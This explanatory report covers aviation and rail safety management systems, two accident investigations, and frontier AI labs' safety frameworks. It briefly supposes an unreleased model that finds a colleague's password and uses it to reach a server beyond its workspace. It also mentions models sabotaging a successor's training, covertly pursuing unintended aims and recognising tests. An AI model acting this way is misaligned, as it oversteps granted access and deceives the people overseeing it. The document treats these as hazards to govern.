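# Safety management systems as a model for governing frontier AI labs

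## What is a safety management system, and what would it mean for an AI lab?

A safety management system (SMS), as used by airlines and aircraft makers, is an organisation-wide system for finding hazards, controlling the risks they create, checking that the controls work and keeping staff reporting problems. It has four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. An SMS concerns the company more than the aircraft. It sets out how reports of a problem reach someone who can act on them, who that person is, and how the company later finds out whether the action helped.

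Several researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed that the companies training the most capable AI models adopt various practices from aviation. Some of the best-known proposals concern aircraft certification, which is separate from a safety management system (SMS).

### Why aviation turned to the organisation

For much of aviation's history, investigators established why an aircraft had crashed, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators then corrected the cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this approach reactive in *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the rule that extended the requirement to have an SMS beyond the airlines. The rule sets out a proactive alternative, in which a company looks for hazards before they hurt anyone.

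The reactive approach achieved a great deal. According to an FAA web page on the origins of the SMS, the first gains came from regulation, operating experience and better engineering, and later ones came from attention to "human factors", meaning the performance of individuals and crews. Accidents still happened, and careful analysis usually found several points at which someone could have broken the chain of events. Safety specialists call an accident an *organisational accident* when its causes include a company's own decisions and attitudes. The reactive approach also became less informative as it succeeded, because the industry had fewer crashes to study and had to learn from smaller events.

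The FAA illustrates the idea with a fictional charter flight. A worker towing the aircraft sees wetness on the right tyre but has three more aircraft to move in 15 minutes. A safety inspector finds hydraulic oil on the hangar floor and sends a janitor to mop it up as a slip hazard. The fueller, recently criticised by a supervisor for working slowly, notices a reddish puddle under the landing gear and says nothing. The pilot, who is new and keen to impress, is interrupted by a passenger's question during the walk-round and doesn't check the right landing gear. An air traffic controller sees the wet tyre and radios the pilot, who assumes the wetness came from a puddle on the taxiway. The fluid ignites on landing. Everyone gets out, but the fire destroys the aircraft. The company fires the pilot, and six months later another worker sees wetness on another tyre.

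Five people saw the fluid, but the company had no way to combine their observations. Firing the pilot did nothing about the rushed schedule or the supervisor who had made a worker afraid of being slow.

### The four components and the loop between them

In the United States, the duties are in Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Safety Management Systems*, in the government's online edition (the eCFR), lists them by component.

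*Safety policy* assigns responsibility for safety. The company must write down its safety objectives, commit resources to the SMS, tell employees what they have to report and define what behaviour it will discipline. It also needs an emergency plan and a code of ethics that makes safety its highest priority. One person, the accountable executive, signs the policy and has final authority over operations, money and staff. The company must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so that someone is responsible for each decision to accept one.

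*Safety risk management* distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an accident or incident. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. In the FAA's story, the leaking hydraulic line is the hazard, and the risk is the chance of a fire together with how bad it would be. A company must carry out safety risk management whenever it introduces a new system, revises an existing one or develops an operating procedure. Staff first describe the system, including its purpose, its surroundings, the people and equipment it needs and its connections to other systems. They use that description to look for hazards, then analyse the risk from each, decide whether it is acceptable and design a control if it is not. Before putting the control into service, the company must judge whether the remaining risk, called *residual risk*,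 would be acceptable. If another company is better placed to deal with a hazard, the company that found it must warn the other. Part 5 requires each company to have a process for deciding what risk is acceptable, but sets no figure itself.

*Safety assurance* means checking whether the controls work in practice. The company monitors its operations, watches for changes in its surroundings, audits itself and investigates incidents. It must run a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. It then compares its results with the objectives in its safety policy. Safety assurance is the busiest part of an airline's SMS, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). Flight recorders log airspeed, control inputs and the state of onboard systems, and analysts look for readings outside set limits. Observers also ride in the cockpit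 on ordinary flights to see how crews normally work.

*Safety promotion* covers training and communication. The company must teach employees the parts of the SMS that are relevant to their jobs and tell them about the hazards relevant to them. Part 5 also requires the company to explain why it took a safety action or changed a procedure.

Two cross-references in the rule connect these lists of duties in a loop. When an assurance review reveals a new hazard or a control that does not work, the company must return to safety risk management, and the risk management rules list such findings as a reason to repeat the process. The company then sets a new or better control, assurance staff check it, and the company explains it to employees, who are then better able to notice the next problem.

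The FAA's 2024 rule gives two examples of this loop. In the first, an airline's pilots begin to find landings at a certain airport more difficult. Each pilot has only a single observation, but the SMS encourages all of them to report, and managers who receive several similar reports start a risk assessment and notify the airport. Without an SMS, the pilots might never have mentioned the problem. The second example involves two companies. A factory technician unknowingly uses a tool that is out of calibration, and months later an airline's pilots report small, recurring problems with the flight controls. The airline passes the reports to the manufacturer, which traces the fault to the tool, changes its calibration process, works out which other aircraft might have the defect and sends maintenance instructions to every operator.

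A company can also document the loop without putting it into practice. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* (2022), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports a common complaint that safety management systems are bureaucratic and remote from real operations, with too much effort spent on preventing departures from procedure. It is also hard to tell whether these systems have reduced accidents.

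### Where the duty comes from, and who has it

The international standards for safety management in aviation are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which is maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's Safety Management Manual (Doc 9859) gives guidance on putting them into practice. Annex 19 applies to states, which then require the companies they oversee to have an SMS. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) states that a standard binds a state only to the extent that the state has not formally notified a difference from it.

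That amendment, which the ICAO Council scheduled to apply from 26 November 2026, extends the SMS requirement to operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, to the maintenance organisations that serve them, and to certified heliports. *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of slides ICAO presented to Middle Eastern regulators, shows that the amendment also requires states to assess each company's SMS periodically, where ICAO had earlier only recommended a review of safety performance. States must also specify when a company with an SMS may resolve a safety problem internally and when the authorities must step in.

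The United States introduced its rule in stages. The FAA began a voluntary pilot project in 2007, and Congress ordered a binding rule for airlines in 2010. The FAA issued that rule in 2015, and airlines have had to comply since 2018, according to Carey's *FAA Extends Timeline For SMS Compliance*. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA in 2020 to include manufacturers as well. The 2024 rule therefore covers companies that both design and build aircraft, engines or propellers, and companies that license their designs for others to build. The FAA also chose to add charter and commuter operators and commercial air tours. According to the trade association NBAA (2024), this brought in almost 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers.

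Most of these companies have until 28 May 2027 to comply. In August 2026, Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* reported that most operators had not yet said they would meet the deadline. The rule still leaves out some businesses. In *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation*, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, calls for an SMS at repair stations and at the remaining operators that carry paying passengers. The American process will have taken twenty years from the pilot project to the charter deadline.

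### What an SMS rests on

An SMS does not replace any of aviation's older safeguards, so an airline with an excellent SMS still may not fly an unapproved aircraft. Part 5 applies only to companies that hold, or have applied for, some other FAA certificate or authorisation. An aircraft needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of its design, and the manufacturer needs a production certificate to build it in series. The airline needs a certificate to operate, and its pilots and mechanics need licences.

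The National Academies committee observes that an airline's own risk management largely extends hazard analyses that others completed when the FAA certified the aircraft and the operation. The airline uses those analyses to decide which data are worth collecting. For certification, the FAA also requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The regulator can demand evidence of a working SMS at any time, and aircraft manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months.

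### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A *frontier developer*, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The term excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. A lab is often like an aircraft manufacturer and an airline combined, because it designs and trains a model and then runs it on its own computers for customers. Its staff may also use the model for months before the public can, which is called *internal deployment*.

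A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The developer typically defines *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

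The difference between a framework and an SMS is easiest to see in a small incident. Suppose an engineer is using an unreleased model to write software and notices that the model has found a colleague's password in a file and used it to reach a server outside its workspace. Nothing breaks, and the engineer changes the password and carries on, much as the janitor mopped up the oil. The model may be well below every capability threshold, in which case the framework might never apply.

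With an SMS, the engineer would report the episode as a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A manager responsible for that hazard would check whether other teams had seen anything similar and consider what a more capable model could do with the same access. The lab might then restrict which files its models can read. It would keep counting attempts to get around the restriction and reopen the assessment if the count rose. It would also tell everyone using the model what had happened and why their permissions had changed. Even without an incident, the lab would go through the same process when it trained a new model, gave an old one new tools or rewrote a monitoring procedure.

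The FAA limits an SMS to activities that directly affect aviation safety, so an airline can leave out its payroll department. A lab that uses its own models throughout its business, including in payroll, would find it harder to decide what to leave out.

### Who has proposed borrowing from aviation

The proposals differ mainly in which part of aviation safety they borrow. An early one, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concerned safety culture. It drew on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, and recommended a *just culture*, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but still face consequences for recklessness and deliberate violations. It used Boeing as a warning that a company can develop a poor safety culture even in an industry known for a good one.

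*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) focuses on cooperation between companies. It draws four lessons from voluntary safety programmes in aviation and four from nuclear power, and addresses most of its recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* makes a similar case for general readers, crediting the airlines' safety record to shared data and joint work.

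Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of risk management in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. From aviation and nuclear power they took the idea of an explicit *risk tolerance*, the most risk an organisation has said it will accept, using the once-in-a-billion-hours standard as their model. They also took probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts map the sequences of events that lead to disaster and estimate the likelihood of each. They add named risk owners, board oversight and an independent audit function. Much of this overlaps with the policy and risk management components of an SMS, although the billion-hour figure comes from certification. They also found it striking that the labs' frameworks generally did not refer to the existing literature on risk management.

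Incident reporting has attracted the most official interest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for a system to report harmful AI events, citing the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports for the FAA. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis wants the incident rules in the European Union's AI Act to follow the aviation principles of keeping reports separate from legal liability and having an independent body investigate.

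Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrowed certification from aviation instead. In a June 2026 essay, he called for regulation modeled on the FAA, with compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models and the power to block or reverse a release that falls short. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likewise describes the policy framework Anthropic published with the essay as an FAA-style testing regime. Certification would give AI the layer on which an aviation SMS rests, but a lab could satisfy it without having a reliable way to hear from the engineer with the stolen password.

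Opinions differ on how much will carry over to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that writers on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic that AI rules can build on proven systems from nuclear power, aviation and other industries. *Beyond Training* calls the combined lessons of aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals "sobering". Aviation tolerates some failures and invests heavily in learning from each, and *Beyond Training* notes that those who govern AI models in use have yet to commit to doing the same.

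No frontier developer appears to have adopted an SMS under that name. None of the twelve policies on METR's list, which predates the 2026 revisions, has the term in its title, though a lab could have several parts of an SMS without using the label. It is less certain whether any regulator requires an AI developer to have one. The first place to look for such a requirement would be the agencies that oversee automated driving, because their work is closest to transport practice.

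## Has it made aviation safer?

The case for copying an SMS depends partly on whether it has worked for airlines. Regulators and accident investigators generally think it has. But the published evidence is thin, and most of it comes from outside transport.

### What the studies measured

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) searched seven databases for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the country's accident investigator, and found 2,009 articles. Thomas kept the 37 that were peer-reviewed, written in English, published since 1980, and measured a safety-related outcome in numbers.

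Of those 37 studies, 23 concerned ordinary injuries to workers, and only 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, which is the main purpose of an airline's SMS. Nineteen studies used objective measures such as accident records or observed behaviour, and the other 18 used self-reports from surveys. Only four of the 14 studies on catastrophes used objective measures.

Three of the 37 studies came from aviation, and none of them compared accident rates at companies with and without an SMS. Researchers in the United Arab Emirates found that employees had better attitudes towards safety where an SMS was in place. An Australian team studied which conditions are associated with which kinds of maintenance error. A Taiwanese team used a survey to work out which parts of an airline's SMS influence the others. Thomas found no rail studies.

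The results on worker injuries are more encouraging. Italian manufacturers with an SMS averaged about 7 accidents a year, compared with 15 for those without one. Studies in Taiwan and India also found lower accident rates at companies with a certified system. But these companies were not randomly assigned their systems, and a company that seeks certification may have had fewer accidents anyway. Many of the studies also asked managers to rate their own safety efforts, and sometimes their results in the same questionnaire. An optimistic manager would rate both highly, which produces a correlation even if the SMS has no effect.

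Thomas found one randomised trial, at 15 American manufacturing sites. The programme it tested improved things like worker involvement, but the researchers did not report whether fewer people got hurt.

It is also doubtful that findings about injuries carry over to disasters. An American study of several industries found only weak evidence that a site's everyday injury rate predicted catastrophic accidents. In Europe, researchers scored hazardous sites with a standard audit of their safety management. The scores did not predict injuries that kept people off work or leaks of dangerous material, although they did predict the accident rates that workers reported to some extent. The most encouraging result came from British offshore oil and gas, where installations with stronger management commitment had fewer accidents.

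Thomas writes in the summary for industry that an SMS appears to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but concludes in the discussion that the question is "unable to be adequately answered by even the most recent research". The more guarded conclusion fits the 37 studies better. Their findings also differed on which components matter, and Thomas suspects that what counts is the effort a company puts into the whole system. A company that wanted to adopt only the most effective parts would have little basis for choosing them.

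### How the FAA estimated the benefits

The FAA had to justify its airline rule before it could observe the results, so it studied past accidents. According to its *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), analysts looked for accidents that airlines could have mitigated by using an SMS to identify hazards and control the risk. They began with 172 accidents and revised the number after comments on the proposed rule.

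This method assumes that the hazard was visible before the accident, and that someone at the airline would have noticed it. It also assumes that the airline would have chosen a control that worked and put it in place in time. Analysts reading an accident report already know which hazard mattered, but the airline would have had to pick it out from many others. The method also assumes that future accidents will resemble past ones.

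When the FAA extended the requirement to charter operators and manufacturers in 2024, it again set out benefits and costs. Most of those companies do not have to comply yet, so the benefits are still only predicted.

### Why the crash record does not settle it

Flying was becoming safer long before regulators made an SMS compulsory. In 2011, Western-built airliners had about one major crash per three million flights worldwide, roughly a third of the 2001 rate, according to the International Air Transport Association. American airlines did not have to comply with the FAA's SMS rule until 2018. Aircraft, pilot training and the sharing of safety data also improved in the meantime, so any of them could explain a later fall in accidents.

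The effect of data sharing is especially hard to separate from that of an SMS, because safety assurance depends on much of the same flight data and many of the same reports. A study that adjusted for better data might remove part of the SMS's own effect.

Airlines also didn't adopt SMSs at random. Some American airlines could start early through the FAA's voluntary project, and the rule later applied to all of them at the same time. Comparing early and late adopters would partly reflect which airlines were keen to volunteer, and comparing the years before and after 2018 would count some early adopters as new ones.

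Crashes are also too rare for one airline to learn much from its own record. Suppose an airline makes 300,000 flights a year and faces a risk of one major crash per three million flights. It would expect one crash in ten years, with about a 37% chance of none. If an SMS halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 61%. Ten years without a crash would therefore be only weak evidence that the SMS had worked. Combining many airlines gives more data, but it brings back the problem of separating the effect of SMSs from everything else that changed over the decade.

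Accident investigations can establish what a particular company did with its SMS, though they can't show the average effect of these systems. Two investigations are unusually detailed.

### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train on the main track at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope leading down to the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil.

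The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) reports in its *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* that the engineer set seven hand brakes. MMA's rules required at least nine, and holding the train on that slope would have taken between 17 and 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes while the locomotives' air brakes were still on, so the test wrongly indicated that the hand brakes would hold the train. Later that evening the lead locomotive caught fire. MMA had repaired its engine eight months earlier with an epoxy-like material that was not strong enough. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the engine down, but it had been supplying air to the brakes. The air slowly leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll.

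The train reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people and, according to the TSB (2025), destroyed 40 buildings.

According to the TSB's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, MMA wrote its SMS in 2002 and submitted it the next year to Transport Canada, the federal transport department, which found that it complied with the regulations. MMA did not begin implementing it until 2010, when Transport Canada came to audit the company. MMA told inspectors that it had been waiting for the department's approval, but Transport Canada does not approve these systems.

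Even after 2010, much of the SMS existed only in the manual. MMA never audited it internally, and employees did not use the toll-free number for reporting safety concerns. The company should have assessed the risk when it moved its crew changes to Nantes and began leaving trains on the slope, but it did not, because it already had rules for securing trains. It also should have made a formal assessment when it began running more long oil trains, but did not.

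An assessment might have revealed how poorly the trains were secured. Nine hand brakes, the minimum in MMA's rules, would not have held this train. Securing it depended on a proper brake test, but managers who checked on crews usually counted the brakes and seldom looked at whether the crew had tested them. The engineer had made 60 trips to Nantes in the previous year, yet no manager had checked in four years how the engineer secured a train there.

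Transport Canada did little to find this out. It didn't audit whether MMA's SMS worked until 2010, seven years after accepting the documents. A second audit in 2012 covered only a few elements, and nobody checked whether MMA had fixed the problems found in the first. Many inspectors thought the audits were a waste of effort. The department could prosecute a railway for breaking the SMS regulations, but not for implementing its own SMS poorly.

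The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified 18 causes and contributing factors in the 2013 Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, including safety processes that the railway, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, lacked or didn't use. One accident at one badly run railway can't establish how much a working safety management system (SMS) would have reduced the risk. But it shows that a regulator can learn very little from reading an SMS manual, and the same would be true of a manual from an AI lab.

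### Washington, 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a published route that passed close to the approach path for one of the airport's runways.

This case is harder for supporters of the SMS than Lac-Mégantic, because much more of the system existed. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had an established SMS with all four components. The airline had one too, as the law required. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls for years, and computers had been recording how near the aircraft came to each other. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board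 (NTSB), brings these records together:

| Record | What it counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | About 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance alerts, 2023–2025 | Cockpit instructions to pilots to avoid another aircraft, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | About 15 a month |
| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–2024 | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
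| FAA radar-based data, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of airport traffic | 5.6 a month |

Many of the 390 monthly encounters were routine flights, because air traffic rules allowed a helicopter pilot who could see an airplane to take responsibility for staying clear of it. Early in the investigation, AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* reported a total of 15,214 encounters over a period with 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of them, the aircraft came much closer, within 1,500 feet horizontally, 200 feet vertically, or both.

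Few people could see the whole pattern. The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's proximity data. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high. On Route 4, 49% of helicopters went above the altitude limit at least once, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The Army brigade's pilots submitted no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, who could spend only half their time on flight safety.

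The Air Traffic Organization had most of the data but did not use it to look for this risk. Its detection system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them focused mainly on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision.

Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without this analysis. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Senior managers did not adopt the idea and, members told investigators, never explained why. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for traffic on the ground. Investigators found no evidence that the Air Traffic Organization had done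 the annual route chart reviews its own rules required.

Underreporting was a problem in the Army but hardly one in the tower. Controllers filed roughly 40 voluntary reports a year about the airport and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. Elsewhere in the Air Traffic Organization, some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to the NTSB until after retiring. Even so, the FAA had plenty of reports and measurements but did not reassess the route in response.

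The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review it and to act on recommendations. It also cites the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other, the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear, and an overloaded tower team. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB include the FAA's failure to follow and fully integrate its own SMS and the Army's failure to finish building one. The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

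The failure may look more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, because before the accident nobody had agreed on how close was too close. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA adopt a definition and publish a database of close encounters. But the controllers had identified the hazard and proposed a control years before the accident, so the failure is only partly excusable. The accident also weakens the reasoning behind the FAA's benefit estimates. An analyst going through old accident reports could easily have marked this collision as one that an SMS would have prevented, even though the organisation responsible for the route already had one.

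### Does an SMS produce safety or paperwork?

Critics have long argued that companies can satisfy an SMS requirement by producing documents. *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013), published in a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, used the Australian review to ask whether enthusiasts had "oversold" the idea. Wendy Tadros, who chaired the TSB at the time of the Lac-Mégantic report, complained that the regulator, Transport Canada, had concentrated on making sure that railways had an SMS, "not how they were using it" (Farmtario, *Railway audit inadequate before Lac-Megantic disaster, TSB says*).

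Thomas offers an explanation of how this can happen. When governments began giving companies more responsibility for their own safety, companies asked what they had to do to comply. Regulators answered with lists of practices that seemed sensible. The lists tend to grow, because a manager who drops an item risks being blamed for the next accident. Companies limit what they spend on safety, so each new item may take time and money from the others, including whichever ones matter most.

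Defenders reply that much of an SMS hardly needs a trial. Thomas points out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and a company that wants to stop an accident from happening again obviously has to find out why it happened. This is a good argument for investigating accidents but a weaker one for the whole package, because the critics worry about what the package displaces.

The more common defence is that an SMS that failed was not a genuine one. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary discussion of rail safety, recorded on openparliament.ca, argued that an SMS works only as well as the safety culture behind it. People in the chemical industry had already made a similar argument. A 2006 review that Thomas cites found that accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted management systems. Most practitioners still believed in such systems and concluded that companies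 had not adopted effective ones.

They may well be right, and both accident reports are consistent with that view. The NTSB, whose chair had welcomed the FAA's 2024 rule as requiring "proven strategies" (NTSB, 2024), responded to the Washington collision by calling for stronger safety management at the FAA and the Army. The TSB likewise wanted Transport Canada to make railways' systems work, and did not propose dropping them. But if every accident is taken as proof that the company lacked a real SMS, no accident can count against the idea. A fair test requires judging the quality of companies' systems in advance, then checking whether companies with better systems have fewer accidents. The European audit of hazardous sites was an attempt at this, and its scores mostly failed to predict the outcomes.

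Canada has spent more than a decade trying to determine whether companies' safety management systems work in practice as well as on paper. After Lac-Mégantic, the TSB recommended that Transport Canada audit railways in enough depth, and often enough, to confirm that their safety processes were effective. The department tightened its regulations in 2015 and had completed 126 comprehensive audits by December 2020. It then acknowledged that such audits could not find every weakness, and in March 2022 it finished its first two audits of effectiveness, both at national railways. Neither company had been evaluating whether its safety procedures worked, and staff did not have enough guidance to investigate incidents properly.

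In March 2025 the TSB was still finding railways whose safety management systems were not effective, and it kept the recommendation open. The Railway Association of Canada argues that government audits come so close together that railways can't make corrections and check whether they work before the next audit begins.

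## How do the labs' existing safety frameworks compare?

A frontier safety framework is the nearest thing a lab has to an SMS manual, and like a manual it records what the company intends to do. But an airline's safety staff start by looking for what could go wrong in the company's daily work, while the people who write a framework start from a short list of catastrophes that a future model might make possible, and plan for those.

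The labs revise these texts often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth version that year, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April and was still the latest in July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it, and has since described several new practices in separate posts.

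### How a framework works

OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons follows the usual sequence. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three categories of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk belongs on the list only if it is plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

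OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each area. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

Next, staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside specialists.

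If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report listing the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and the residual risk. The committee recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI promises not to release a model at High until the safeguards are good enough. For a model at Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and it says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

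Much of this would be familiar to an airline's risk managers. The main difference is that an airline must go through the process for any new system or operating procedure, while OpenAI does so when a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover.

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another concerns AI systems that could take over or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. The remaining threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training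 of its successor. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's does.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in April. A model that reaches the lower tier gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. This addresses a weakness of any system built on thresholds, where a lab may do little about a growing risk until a model crosses a threshold. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups.

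### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't, because pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace.

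Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the research-automation threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

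Neither promise applies when several labs are closely matched and at least one of them has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of public document. The first is the *Risk Report*, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and say whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

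Some of the rules for these reports resemble safety assurance. Anthropic must disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. It must also review whether its decisions to use certain models internally between reports still seem reasonable. If it wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, it must publish its analysis of the competition, and the board must approve the report.

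Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic argues from eight numbered claims about the danger that a model might secretly pursue aims its developers did not intend, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. The listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

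The second document is the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic says these are public goals, not hard commitments, and that it will openly grade itself on them. It may change the goals, but it says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October 2026, about three months early. It based this on a comparison of its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. The goal was specific enough for others to see what would count as success, but Anthropic made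 the comparison itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported a newer goal, which is to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

Outsiders have therefore lost a simple promise they could hold Anthropic to, but gained a good deal of information about its reasoning. This may be an improvement for people trying to understand the risks, but it is clearly a loss for anyone who wanted assurance that Anthropic would stop at a certain point.

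### How firmly the labs promise to stop

OpenAI loosened its own promises earlier, in April 2025. It may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

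The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. The index is a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI's halt rule was soon tested. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and its largest planned run was still on hold. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, the first it had placed at that level, and described the stronger safeguards it would require for release.

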